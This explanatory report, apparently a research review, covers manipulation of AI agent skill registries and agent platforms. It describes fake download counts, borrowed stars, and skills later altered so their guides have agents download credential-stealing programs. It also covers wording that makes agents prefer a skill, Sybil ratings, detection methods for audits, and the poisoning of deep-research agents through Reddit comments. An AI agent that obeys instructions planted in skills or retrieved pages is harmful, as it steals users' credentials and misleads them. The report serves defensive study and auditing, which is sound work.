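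To test whether an agent would choose the skill, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find one for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill, explaining that it had the highest score. The search results show each skill's name, summary and score, and the score depends partly on downloads. But this was a single trial, and the agent might have made the same choice without the fake downloads if the skill's text already matched the request best.

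Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in under 24 hours. Silverfort also used its report to promote its own security plugin.

ClawHub's separate install count looks harder to fake. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, it counts each logged-in user once per skill, even if they reinstall it. To inflate the count, a manipulator would need Sybil accounts, which are accounts that one operator runs but makes look independent. But the count does not fall when someone uninstalls a skill, so each Sybil account would have a lasting effect.

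Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people tried to inflate their install counts on skills.sh within days of its launch. Vercel responded by giving suspicious installs less weight or removing their source from the leaderboard.

### Borrowing trust

A manipulator can attach a skill to something that already has a high count instead of faking one. GitHub stars belong to a whole repository, so a skill in a popular repository appears with the repository's total even if nobody has tried that skill.

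The security firm AIR used this in a test that it published in June 2026. AIR presented its skill as a way to build a brand's web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted the skill to a repository that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. AIR used a pull request, a proposed change that a repository's maintainers can accept or reject, and they accepted it after a few days. The company then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

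The skill told agents to follow the setup instructions on an outside website, which looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and AIR had a commercial interest in making the danger look large because it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much the borrowed stars contributed, because a marketer who tapped on the advertisement may never have looked at the star count.

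Other parts of the story are easier to check. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Johannes Hoppe (2026) traced the pull request, its review and the file on GitHub, and found the skill still in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. Hoppe found nothing malicious in the skill's text. Its instructions for the agent were to rely on the official documentation, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details, which would be sensible advice for a new tool. Only the web address was wrong, and a maintainer would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

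A manipulator can also take over an established developer's account. The attacker would then inherit the developer's download counts, stars and reputation, O'Reilly told 404 Media. Attackers can also exploit people's trust in a project's name. When OpenClaw gave up its original name, Clawdbot, in January, attackers took the project's old social media handles within hours and began impersonating it, O'Reilly told The Stack.

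### Earning trust and then changing the content

AIR changed only the page its skill linked to, but in July 2026 attackers changed the skills themselves after installs had begun to accumulate. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which mainly imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills.

On 2 July, the attackers registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names very close to Paperclip's, and copied the tool's entire source code. Three days later, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals, and one already had 2,264 installs. On 6 July, the attackers added malicious code elsewhere in the repository, and on 11 July they added a false installation guide to the skills. Agents that followed it would download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords, access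 keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

The skills kept their names and the install counts they had built up while harmless. On the day of the change, the leading skill was eighth on the site's Trending list. The list showed 7,800 installs for that skill and 46,600 for six skills in the family. By 2 August, the family's total had passed 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

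The total of 1.7 million counts installs, and Zenity does not know how many victims there were. The total combines the counters of several related skills, so a person who installed six of them counts six times. Several of the counters stood near 300,000, which suggests that many installs fetched all of the skills at once. Repeat installs can also raise the total because, according to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the site removes duplicates only within the same hour. A company that automatically sets up new machines several times a day could add to the total each time. Some of the installs may also have been fake, given the earlier attempts to inflate counts on the site.

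Installing a skill also did not necessarily lead to theft. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, and the harmful instruction was in the separate guide, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Because agents load skills in stages, this kept the instruction out of sight. Other skills in the family referred agents to the skill with the guide, so they could lead to the theft without containing the instruction themselves.

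The same attackers were much less successful with ordinary software. They uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public catalogue for the programming language Python, and other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills, however, stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after the change. In February, Vercel had described an automatic review that reruns whenever a skill's files change, so the new guide should have triggered it. A change like AIR's would not have triggered it, because the skill's own files stayed the same.

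The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security for AI agents. Zenity's account is still easier to test than AIR's, because it gives the dates of individual changes and archived copies of skills.sh show the skills on the Trending list.

### Wording a skill to rank higher

A manipulator who controls only a skill's text can still affect its rank. Registries often search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The closer a skill's list is to the search query's, the higher the skill ranks.

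Saha and colleagues tested how far a few extra words could shift this. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. A program searched for a 20-token string, about 1% of the average file's length, to add to each SKILL.md. It tried many candidates and kept those that brought the file closer to a query such as "travel". The program needed only the similarity scores, not access to the embedding model's internals. The strings made little sense to a human reader, and the skills' instructions and code stayed the same.

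The researchers first checked whether each altered skill scored higher than its original, then ranked the altered version against the top 20 skills in its category. The table shows the results when an OpenAI embedding model did the ranking. In the last two rows, the program chose the words using a different model, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

| Model used to choose the words | Altered skill beat original | Average gain in score | In top 3 | In top 10 |
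|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 86.14% | 16.40% | 56.00% | 80.00% |
| BAAI bge-base | 80.20% | 1.28% | 13.86% | 50.50% |
| BAAI bge-small | 79.21% | 1.33% | 17.82% | 49.50% |

A skill picked at random from a list of 20 would be in the top ten 50% of the time and in the top three 15% of the time. Compared with that, the 80% in the top ten in the first row is a moderate gain, and the 56% in the top three is a large one. Words chosen with the BAAI models barely improved rankings. Skills with those words beat the originals in about 80% of cases, but usually by too little to overtake other skills.

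The attack also did poorly when the BAAI models did the ranking. Even when the words were chosen for the model doing the ranking, they beat the original only 53% of the time with the larger model and 45% with the smaller. A second method, which needs access to the model's internals, raised these figures only to 64% and 56%. The headline result therefore depends on OpenAI's model, but ClawHub used that model in March 2026, according to *SDO*, a blog post that analyses the registry's source code.

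### How many downloads good wording is worth

In the model of ClawHub's search score by Saha and colleagues, downloads add 0.08 × log(1 + downloads) to a skill's relevance. *SDO* confirms that the logarithm is the natural one, which gives these values:

| Downloads | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 579 (average in the ClawHub sample) | 0.51 |
| 4,000 (O'Reilly's test skill) | 0.66 |
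| 20,000 (requested by Silverfort) | 0.79 |

Suppose two skills for renaming photographs are equally relevant to a search, and neither has any downloads. If one skill's author fakes 4,000 downloads, that skill gains a lead of 0.66. If both had started with 579 downloads and the author had raised one to 4,000, its lead would be only 0.15.

Relevance can outweigh either lead. Similarity in meaning adds between 0 and about 1 point. If the query exactly matches the skill's slug, the short name in its web address, the skill gains another 1.4 points. It would need almost 40 million downloads to gain as much from popularity.

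O'Reilly and Silverfort could still reach first place because many skills in a category are about equally relevant, so downloads decide their order. People can also sort ClawHub by downloads, which ignores relevance and uses no logarithm to shrink the difference between 579 and 4,000. O'Reilly complained to The Stack that the site actively encouraged this.

The exact values may have changed since. In May 2026, OpenClaw described downloads as a small logarithmic factor and a tie-breaker. By June, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation also mentioned a cap on popularity, without giving its size. A cap would limit the gain from very large fake download counts, but the first few hundred downloads might still count in full.

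Saha and colleagues used the formula to test whether wording can overcome a lack of popularity. When they gave the altered skills the average of 579 downloads, these beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. They then followed the downloads of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub for an hour and calculated how an altered version of each would score with no downloads. The altered versions won in 94% of cases at launch and in 40% after one hour.

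The drop shows how small the advantage from wording was. The competing skills had gained downloads during the hour, and under the formula ten downloads add 0.19 points. A manipulator could offset the drop with a few fake downloads. The researchers ran these tests on their own computers and did not upload the altered skills, so the results show how the formula behaves rather than what happened on ClawHub.

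Some evidence from the live registry comes from one skill author's informal account, Wei Zhang's *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*. Zhang reports publishing 13 video-editing skills, only two of which appeared in searches during the first three days. After Zhang changed names and descriptions but not the code, 12 ranked first for at least one keyword by the fifth day. Skills whose slug contained the search term scored above 3.0, while those with a brand name as their slug never scored much above 2.0. That gap is roughly what the bonus for an exact match would produce.

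Zhang chose the keywords, and some may have had little competition. Ten of the 12 skills vanished from the results overnight after ClawHub changed its search code. Two of them returned to first place within half an hour after Zhang republished them with a new version number. Zhang was not trying to deceive anyone about what the skills did, and OpenClaw advises publishers to use the words people search for. However, the publisher of a harmful skill can use the same methods, and its rank alone would not distinguish it from an honest one.

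### Wording a skill so that agents choose it

Once a search has produced several candidates, an agent still has to pick one. Saha and colleagues tested this choice by giving an agent two versions of the same skill. They added one sentence to the description of one version and left its function unchanged. The sentence did one of four things:

- exaggerated what the skill could do
- told agents to prefer it
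- claimed that its author updated it regularly
- claimed that it was secure or trusted

Each model made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, all running in an agent program called Hermes. On average, they chose the altered version 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gemma and Qwen chose it more than 80% of the time. Exaggeration and direct instructions worked best, but all four kinds of sentence had an effect.

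The added sentence may not explain the whole difference. In the paper's printed examples, the altered version also has a new name ending in "-pro", which could make it look like an improved edition. One example also lists the altered version first. Allouah and colleagues found in their mock shop that some agents favour particular positions in a list, so the order could explain part of the preference if it stayed the same throughout.

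Both versions in the test also did the same job, so the test measures how wording affects an agent's choice between equivalent skills. Praise would probably matter less if one skill were clearly better suited to the task. But agents may often face such choices in large registries, where many skills do nearly the same thing. A manipulator who has copied a popular skill, as the attackers did with Paperclip's, would need agents to prefer the copy only slightly.

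Saha and colleagues tested ranking and choice separately, so they did not measure how often a skill would pass both. Multiplying the two rates would not give a reliable estimate, because an agent searching ClawHub would usually see more than two candidates, along with their scores.

### When a single reviewer can distort the ratings

The methods so far involve large fake counts or control over a skill's text, but a manipulator may be able to leave only one or two ratings from a single account. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, used simulations to examine when so few ratings are enough to distort a ranking.

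The model has 50 items, each with a true quality that users cannot see. Honest users give each item one to five stars, and their ratings vary randomly around its true quality. Every item starts with the same number of honest ratings, either zero, two, five or ten. A single malicious reviewer then gives the worst item the highest possible rating and the best item the lowest.

More honest users arrive one at a time and decide which item to rate, partly by looking at the current averages. The model uses a softmax rule, in which the chance of choosing item i is proportional to

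e^(β × r(i))

where r(i) is the item's average rating and β sets how strongly users follow it. At β = 1.5, the lowest value in the study, an item with four stars is about 4.5 times as likely to attract the next user as one with three. At β = 4, the highest, it is about 55 times as likely.

The two malicious ratings did the most damage when there were no earlier honest ones. With two honest ratings per item, they had much less effect on the overall accuracy of the averages, and with five or ten the effect was close to zero. Much of this follows from how averages work. Suppose a renaming procedure that loses files deserves two stars. One fake five-star rating gives it an average of 5 if nobody else has rated it, 3 if two honest users have given it two stars, and about 2.3 if ten have.

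The attack was better at raising the worst item than at pushing down the best one. In preliminary analyses, Fujisaki and Yang also found that a reviewer who distorted the ratings of many items did less harm than one who targeted only two. They attribute this to a broad attack partly evening out the rating differences that the popularity effect would otherwise amplify.

In further simulations, some users were contrarians, who preferred to rate items with low averages. This reduced the damage, and most of the benefit came from raising their share from zero to 10%. Raising it beyond about 30% made little further difference. Contrarians mainly kept the worst item from rising, because they didn't give it the extra attention that its inflated score attracted from other users. They were less reliable at restoring the best item after the attack pushed it down.

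Fujisaki and Yang did not test this simple model against data from a real platform. It has one attacker, who acts only at the start, and its honest users rate an item on its quality alone, even when they can see a high score. Real users may be influenced by the score, as they were in the upvote experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, so a fake rating could do more damage in practice than in the simulation.

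Many skills and posts have so little feedback that a single account can make a difference. Most ClawHub listings have no stars or comments, and more than half of Moltbook posts have no upvotes. Upvotes are summed, not averaged, so one fake upvote cannot give a post a perfect score, but in a list sorted only by votes it would lift the post above every post with none.

Agents may also lack the variety that helped in the simulation, since visible counts influenced every model Hashemi and colleagues tested. A platform could add variety itself by showing some agents items with few or low ratings, which would partly make up for the lack of contrarians.

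## How can an audit show that a ranking was manipulated?

Suppose the photo-renaming skill that leaves out the backup climbs from fortieth place to second in a week. An auditor who suspects manipulation needs separate data for each of three questions: whether accounts acted together, whether their activity changed the ranking, and whether anyone saw the new ranking.

| Question | Data that can answer it | Who has the data |
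|---|---|---|
| Did accounts act together? | Times of votes, comments and ratings; their text; payments between accounts; internet addresses | Some is public, the platform has the rest |
| Did this change the ranking? | Copies of the ranking over time, and an estimate of the ranking without the suspect activity | Outsiders can save copies, but only the platform can recalculate exactly |
| Did anyone see the result? | Records of what each person or agent was shown | The platform; outsiders can record what their own test accounts see |

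Showing that suspect votes changed a skill's ranking is hard because it requires estimating where the skill would have ranked without them. Hashemi and colleagues could compare against a world without visible counts, but a real platform has no such comparison. The platform can delete the suspect votes and recalculate the ranking, although this leaves in any genuine votes they attracted. An outsider usually has to compare the skill with similar skills that had no suspicious activity.

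### Bursts of activity

Accounts that act together often do so within minutes of one another. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such bursts in 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments by 11,874 agents on Moltbook from 28 January to 26 February 2026. By default, their rule marks a "coordination episode" when at least five different agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes. Six comments on the renaming post between 9:00 and 9:04 would count, but six comments an hour apart would not. Overlapping windows are merged into one episode.

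The default rule found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.78 agents and a length of about four minutes. Nearly all of the dataset's 158,924 activity records are posts and comments, so these episodes must be bursts of comments much more than of votes.

The researchers measured visibility by saving copies of Moltbook's feeds, on average 10.5 hours apart, and counting how often each post appeared. They matched each coordinated post with others from the same submolt and a similar time, accounting for factors such as how active the author was. Coordinated posts had about six times as many comments and upvotes in their first five days as the matched posts (506% more), and their exposure in the saved feeds was about 3.4 times as high (243% higher).

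Mukherjee and colleagues call these figures associations and do not claim that the bursts caused them. The engagement figure includes comments from the burst itself. Posts in the dataset average about 1.8 comments. If each of the 8.78 agents in an average burst added one comment to a post with that many, its total would be about 500% above the average even if the burst attracted nobody else. The matched posts may have had a different average, but this rough check suggests that the burst alone could explain most of the 506%.

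The exposure figure does not have this problem, but cause and effect could be reversed. Agents comment on posts they can see, so a high place in the feed may produce a burst of comments. Feeds saved ten hours apart cannot show which came first. Fast reactions are also normal on Moltbook, where *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds. The exposure data are also thin, since the 31 saved feeds contain 3,100 appearances of posts in all, fewer than the number of coordinated posts in the comparison.

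The labels are uncertain too. Mukherjee and colleagues built them from bursts and from Moltbook's own spam marks, which can be late or wrong, and nobody checked them by hand. The results also depend on the rule:

| Rule | Episodes or posts | Extra engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents in 10 minutes | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 agents in 10 minutes (default) | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
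| 7 agents in 10 minutes | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |
| Default, without system-linked accounts | 2,375 | 365% | 105% |

The default gave the highest figures of the six settings. The seven-agent rule gave the lowest, although bigger bursts should have had a larger effect if bursts pushed posts up the feed. The last row excludes accounts linked to running the platform, which removed more than half of the coordinated posts and more than half of the extra exposure, so much of the activity the rule flagged was probably routine.

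### Traits that accounts share

Accounts run by one person may also post the same text, have similar names or behave as if the same script runs them. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied four tests to 174,458 Moltbook agents and classed the 66.1% that met at least one as "puppets".

| Test | What triggers it | Agents flagged | Share of all agents |
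|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | Three or more posts in a row by one agent, each less than a second apart | 98,504 | 56.5% |
| Duplicate text | Nearly identical posts by one agent or a group | 80,960 | 46.4% |
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 | 0.2% |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 | 0.02% |
| Any of the four | | 115,232 | 66.1% |

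The burst test alone flagged 85% of the puppets. Without it, the total would fall to at most 46.7%. The test can't show whether accounts act together, because it is applied to one agent at a time. Lu and colleagues reason that a person could not post three times in a second, but every member of Moltbook is supposed to be a program. An agent whose software sends three waiting posts at once would count as a puppet even if its owner had no other account.

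The duplicate-text test has a similar weakness, since a single agent that repeats itself can trigger it. Only the synchrony test always requires several accounts, and it flagged 27. Its five-second threshold is very strict, so the low figure doesn't show that coordination is rare. Mukherjee and colleagues allowed ten minutes and found thousands of episodes on the same site.

Lu and colleagues inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94% of the flags correct. An inspector can see that an account posts like a script but can rarely tell from its posts who owns it. Lu and colleagues call 66.1% a lower bound because their text test misses paraphrases, but that would follow only if the tests seldom flagged independent agents. Requiring two signals instead of one lowers the figure to 37.0%, and requiring three leaves 32 agents.

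Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller share in Moltbook's first nine days, when 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%) had names that followed a shared pattern, were active at the same times, or posted duplicate text. One name had 141 numbered variants, and the two agents with the most similar timing overlapped in 95.3% of their active periods.

The largest operation identified involved CLAW, a cryptocurrency token. An identical message for minting the token appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names, an average of about 18 times per name. This is stronger evidence that the accounts were connected than fast posting is, though unrelated owners who followed the same minting instructions would also have posted identical text. Even if the accounts were coordinated, that would not show that they were trying to manipulate the ranking. The posts may have been meant to create tokens, in which case their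 position in the feed hardly mattered.

Comparing totals sometimes reveals more than any of these tests. Four posts in the data had scores between 585,886 and 730,718, at least 21 times the number of agents in the dataset. These scores are hard to believe, even though registered agents that never posted could also vote, because at most 10,037 agents were active in any one day. One post on the site described a flaw that let an agent have several votes counted by sending them at the same moment. *Form Without Function*, whose 40 days of data include this period, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook probably corrected or removed the scores later.

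If one agent produced those votes, a rule that looks for five different agents would have missed it. The inflated scores can also mislead researchers. Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks averaged six times the score of normal posts (309.3 against 51.3), but these four posts supplied more than half of the attack posts' total points.

### Fake stars on GitHub

StarScout is the best-known detector of fake engagement. According to CyberInsider's *GitHub plagued by 4.5 million fake stars problem misleading users*, it looks for accounts that do little except give stars, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories in synchronised bursts. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) used it to search a public archive of GitHub activity from 2019 to 2024. An earlier version of the study, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), counted 60.5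 million users and 610 million stars in the archive.

The study also found that the stars helped promote a repository for less than two months. It is one of the few audits to address both whether accounts acted together and whether doing so worked.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* concludes that its evidence is not enough to justify removing a repository or account. That would usually take private GitHub data, such as IP addresses, that researchers can't see. StarScout, the paper's detection tool, uses several thresholds set by judgement, including a minimum of 50 stars in many parts of the detection. Even if it were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, about 180 would be flagged wrongly.

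*Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) uses StarScout to detect fake stars and adds tests for other ways of making a project look established, including falsely credited contributors and automatic updates that imitate real maintenance. These tests matter because a manipulator who cannot safely buy stars can fake a history of activity instead.

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) applied a simpler check to software for building AI agents. It flagged any star with at least two warning signs, such as an account created the same day, an empty profile, or an hour in which the repository gained 50 or more stars. AutoGPT, an early agent program, was among the three repositories with the highest shares of flagged stars. But 60.7% of its flagged stars came during surges, the largest of which was in April 2023, when excitement about ChatGPT had made AutoGPT famous.

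Many of those stars were probably genuine. Requiring two signs of manipulation normally guards against mistakes, but it helps less when both signs have the same cause. A project that suddenly becomes famous attracts people who join GitHub just to see it, and they arrive in the same hour with new accounts and empty profiles.

Ordinary publicity also produces bursts of stars. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) tracked 138 AI repositories after someone posted them on Hacker News, a technology forum. They gained an average of 121 stars in the first 24 hours and 289 in the first week. Spread evenly, 121 stars a day is about five an hour, but a repository that received half of them in one hour would exceed the threshold of 50.

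### Who paid for the accounts

Some platforms also record payments, which can connect accounts that post at different times and in different words. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the identities and ratings of AI agents on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. An agent can look up another agent's ratings before hiring or paying it. Anyone except the rated agent's owner or operator can submit a rating, at no cost beyond a transaction fee.

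Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 in all. A new account needs currency to pay its first fee, so they traced who first sent money to each reviewer. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same family. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way as likely Sybil accounts, then recalculated every agent's score without their ratings.

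| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

At Base's prices, a thousand fake ratings cost $2.70 in fees. The median agent needed just one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90 out of 100. The registry puts almost no limit on the value of a rating, so a single extreme rating could lower the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it has 1,552 ratings.

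A shared funder does not prove that two accounts have the same owner. Two strangers can have the same funder if they both withdrew their first coins from the same exchange. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange may well pay its customers from an ordinary account. Some platforms also register agents on behalf of their users, and if a platform pays its users' first fees, those users would all have the same funder.

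The evidence is better for some groups. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 reviewers to one operator, who had funded them through a contract. Each reviewer gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. That pattern is very hard to explain as the work of 80 independent customers.

The researchers also checked whether reviewers could have been customers. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the type of payment that a customer would normally have made. This check does not depend on the funding rule, so it strengthens the case that most ratings do not describe real transactions. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without one. Nobody verifies the claim, so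 fake reviewers can make it too.

Not all the flagged ratings look like attempts to raise a score. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the removal lowered the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but raised the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1. In one BNB group, 20 reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings, and 73% of them were scores of 70. A service that automatically tests agents from several accounts might produce similar data even if its operators didn't intend to deceive anyone.

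The effect on rankings is less clear than the effect on scores, because ERC-8004 has no official ranking. Each user decides which reviewers to count and how to combine their ratings. Xiong and colleagues used a plain average of all ratings, which the standard warns against. They did not study whether anyone chose an agent or lost money because of a false score.

### Ratings with an unusual distribution

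An audit can also start with rating totals and look at accounts only afterwards. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, compare how many ratings of each value an item received in a given period with how many it would normally receive. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far they would move. They then look up which accounts gave the ratings.

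Small samples nearly always differ from the usual distribution of ratings, even when nobody cheats, so the method subtracts the distance expected by chance. Suppose users usually give renaming skills four and five stars equally often, and one skill receives four ratings in a week. If all four are fives, half of them would have to move by one star to match the usual split, so the distance is 0.5.

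| Five-star ratings out of four | Probability by chance | Distance | Distance minus 0.1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | 0.50 | +0.3125 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | 0.25 | +0.0625 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | −0.1875 |

The distance expected by chance is (2 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.25 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 0.1875. Four fives therefore count as evidence of 0.3125, and an even split counts as −0.1875. The same split is stronger evidence when there are more ratings. With 40 ratings, the expected distance falls to about 0.063, so 30 fives would count as 0.187, three times as much as three fives out of four.

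An account's score is the sum of these figures over all its ratings. Without the subtraction, an innocent user who rated 20 skills would collect about 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75 points by chance. A manipulator who took part in five campaigns like the one with four fives would collect 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and look less suspicious. With the subtraction, the innocent user's expected score is about zero and the manipulator's is 5 × 0.3125, or about 1.56.

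Guo and colleagues tested the method by inserting invented campaigns into old Amazon reviews, so they knew which accounts were guilty. They measured how often the method gave a guilty account a higher score than an innocent one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the same fake ratings came from fewer accounts, each used more often, this figure rose from 0.500 to 0.797. It was 0.909 for campaigns that left the average rating unchanged, for example by replacing two fours with a three and a five. A method based on averages did no better than guessing on these campaigns.

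The method depends on attackers reusing accounts, and Guo and colleagues exclude single attacks and disposable accounts from its scope. This is a serious limitation where accounts cost almost nothing, as on ERC-8004. The method also requires knowing the usual distribution of ratings, which is impossible for a new skill or for the many ClawHub listings with no stars or comments. It would be of little use on Moltbook's votes, over 99% of which are upvotes. An unusual distribution may also have an innocent cause. If an update made the renaming skill lose files, for example, a surge of one-star ratings would be accurate.

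### Tests from outside

None of these methods shows what a user or agent saw. Auditors without access to a platform's records can find out by posing as ordinary users, asking the questions such users would ask and recording the answers. They have to ask each question many times to detect a change, because the answers vary even when nothing has changed.

A study of restaurant recommendations shows how much care an audit takes. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali, then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for recommendations. The questions came from eight invented users, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café. Pitenin published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards. Over seven days, 2,208 answers recommended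 only 689 of the venues. Pitenin needed the full list to calculate that the other 85.6% never appeared.

An early version of the analysis suggested that the odds of a recommendation were 1.70 times as high for venues listed on Foursquare, a directory of places. But the program that matched names in the answers to names on the list made more mistakes for venues that were not on Foursquare. When an assistant recommended one of these under a slightly different name, the program often failed to count it. After Pitenin fixed the matching, the ratio fell to 0.84, which was not distinguishable from no effect.

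Another false result, that venues with listed opening hours were less likely to be recommended, survived the usual statistical corrections. It came from 70 venues that Pitenin had added to the list because the assistants had named them. The request used to look up those venues had left out their opening hours. An auditor of skills could easily make both mistakes, since registries contain many copies with nearly the same name, and the auditor may first learn of a skill because an agent recommended it.

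The answers were also unstable. When Pitenin repeated a question word for word, the two answers shared only 22% to 45% of the venues that appeared in either, depending on the system. Repeating some questions two weeks later gave about the same overlap, so the differences were mostly random. A skill may therefore appear in one answer and be missing from a later one even though its ranking hasn't changed.

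Pitenin used the companies' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently. Norly, which paid for the study, sells tools for improving businesses' visibility in AI answers. The plan published in advance and the Foursquare result, which went against what Pitenin expected, offer some protection against bias.

The security firm Island has run less formal tests with malicious projects. It found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, over 800 of which posed as skills or as MCP servers (programs that give agents extra tools), according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). Island asked assistants for tools without giving them a link. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but also gave the installation steps for a malicious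 one. In other runs, it inspected the same repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

These tests prove that an assistant can show users a malicious project, but not how often this happens or why. In October 2026, Island reported on 88 repositories with faked stars, copies and development histories, one of which ChatGPT recommended in a new session. Neely (2026) notes in *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* that Island could not say which signal led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers had tried to influence AI systems. To test whether stars affect recommendations, an auditor could build harmless projects that differ only in their number of stars and ask an assistant about them many times.

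### Honest crowds and manipulators who adapt

People and agents also act together for good reasons. The most discussed post in the MoltGraph dataset warned that skills are unsigned programs that could carry an attack, and drew 2,489 comments from 895 agents. Fast replies to such a warning could meet the rule of five agents in ten minutes as easily as paid comments could. A developer who asks a few hundred newsletter readers to try a new skill will also cause a burst of activity without deceiving anyone.

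Even a good test produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills have manipulated ratings, and a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 skills with manipulated ratings and 495 with genuine ones, so about 85% of its flags will be wrong. A registry could use such a test to decide which skills to examine more closely, but not which to delete. Automatic deletion would also let manipulators get a competitor's skill removed by buying fake votes for it.

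Manipulators who know a detection rule can change their behaviour to avoid it. They can spread votes out so that they don't form a burst, and use a language model to word every comment differently. Separate funding would hide the link that Xiong and colleagues relied on, though it takes more effort. Most published results describe manipulators who had little reason to hide, and the same tests would probably catch fewer manipulators with more reason to do so.

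Manipulating a ranking requires changing the count or the text that determines it. But when a skill has only two ratings or a post has no votes, the necessary change may be too small to detect. In the example above, four honest users would all give five stars one time in sixteen. To investigate, the platform would then need its private records, such as whether the four accounts signed in from the same address.

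## How does one false comment or write-up steer an agent?

If a page that already ranks well in search results lets the public write on it, an attacker can post there instead of trying to push another page up the ranking. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) at Cornell Tech studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent answers a question by running many web searches, reading the results and writing a report with cited sources. Although the agent words its searches differently each time, they often led to the same few pages, many of them Reddit threads. This makes it easier for an attacker to predict which pages the agent will read.

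### Pages that keep coming back

The recurrence of a page is the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it. Suppose people use 11 different wordings to ask an agent how to rename holiday photographs, and it retrieves the same Reddit thread for eight of them. The thread's recurrence is 8/11, or 73%, so a false comment there could reach the agent for up to eight of the 11 wordings. The agent might still cut the comment for length or ignore it.

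The researchers tested agents with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, antivirus software, restaurants, cryptocurrency and dating apps. Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were open-source; they searched Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers also tested two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, but could see only which pages their reports cited. They counted pages from eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, as user-generated content.

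| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations | User-generated pages that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 54 |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 163 |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 40 |
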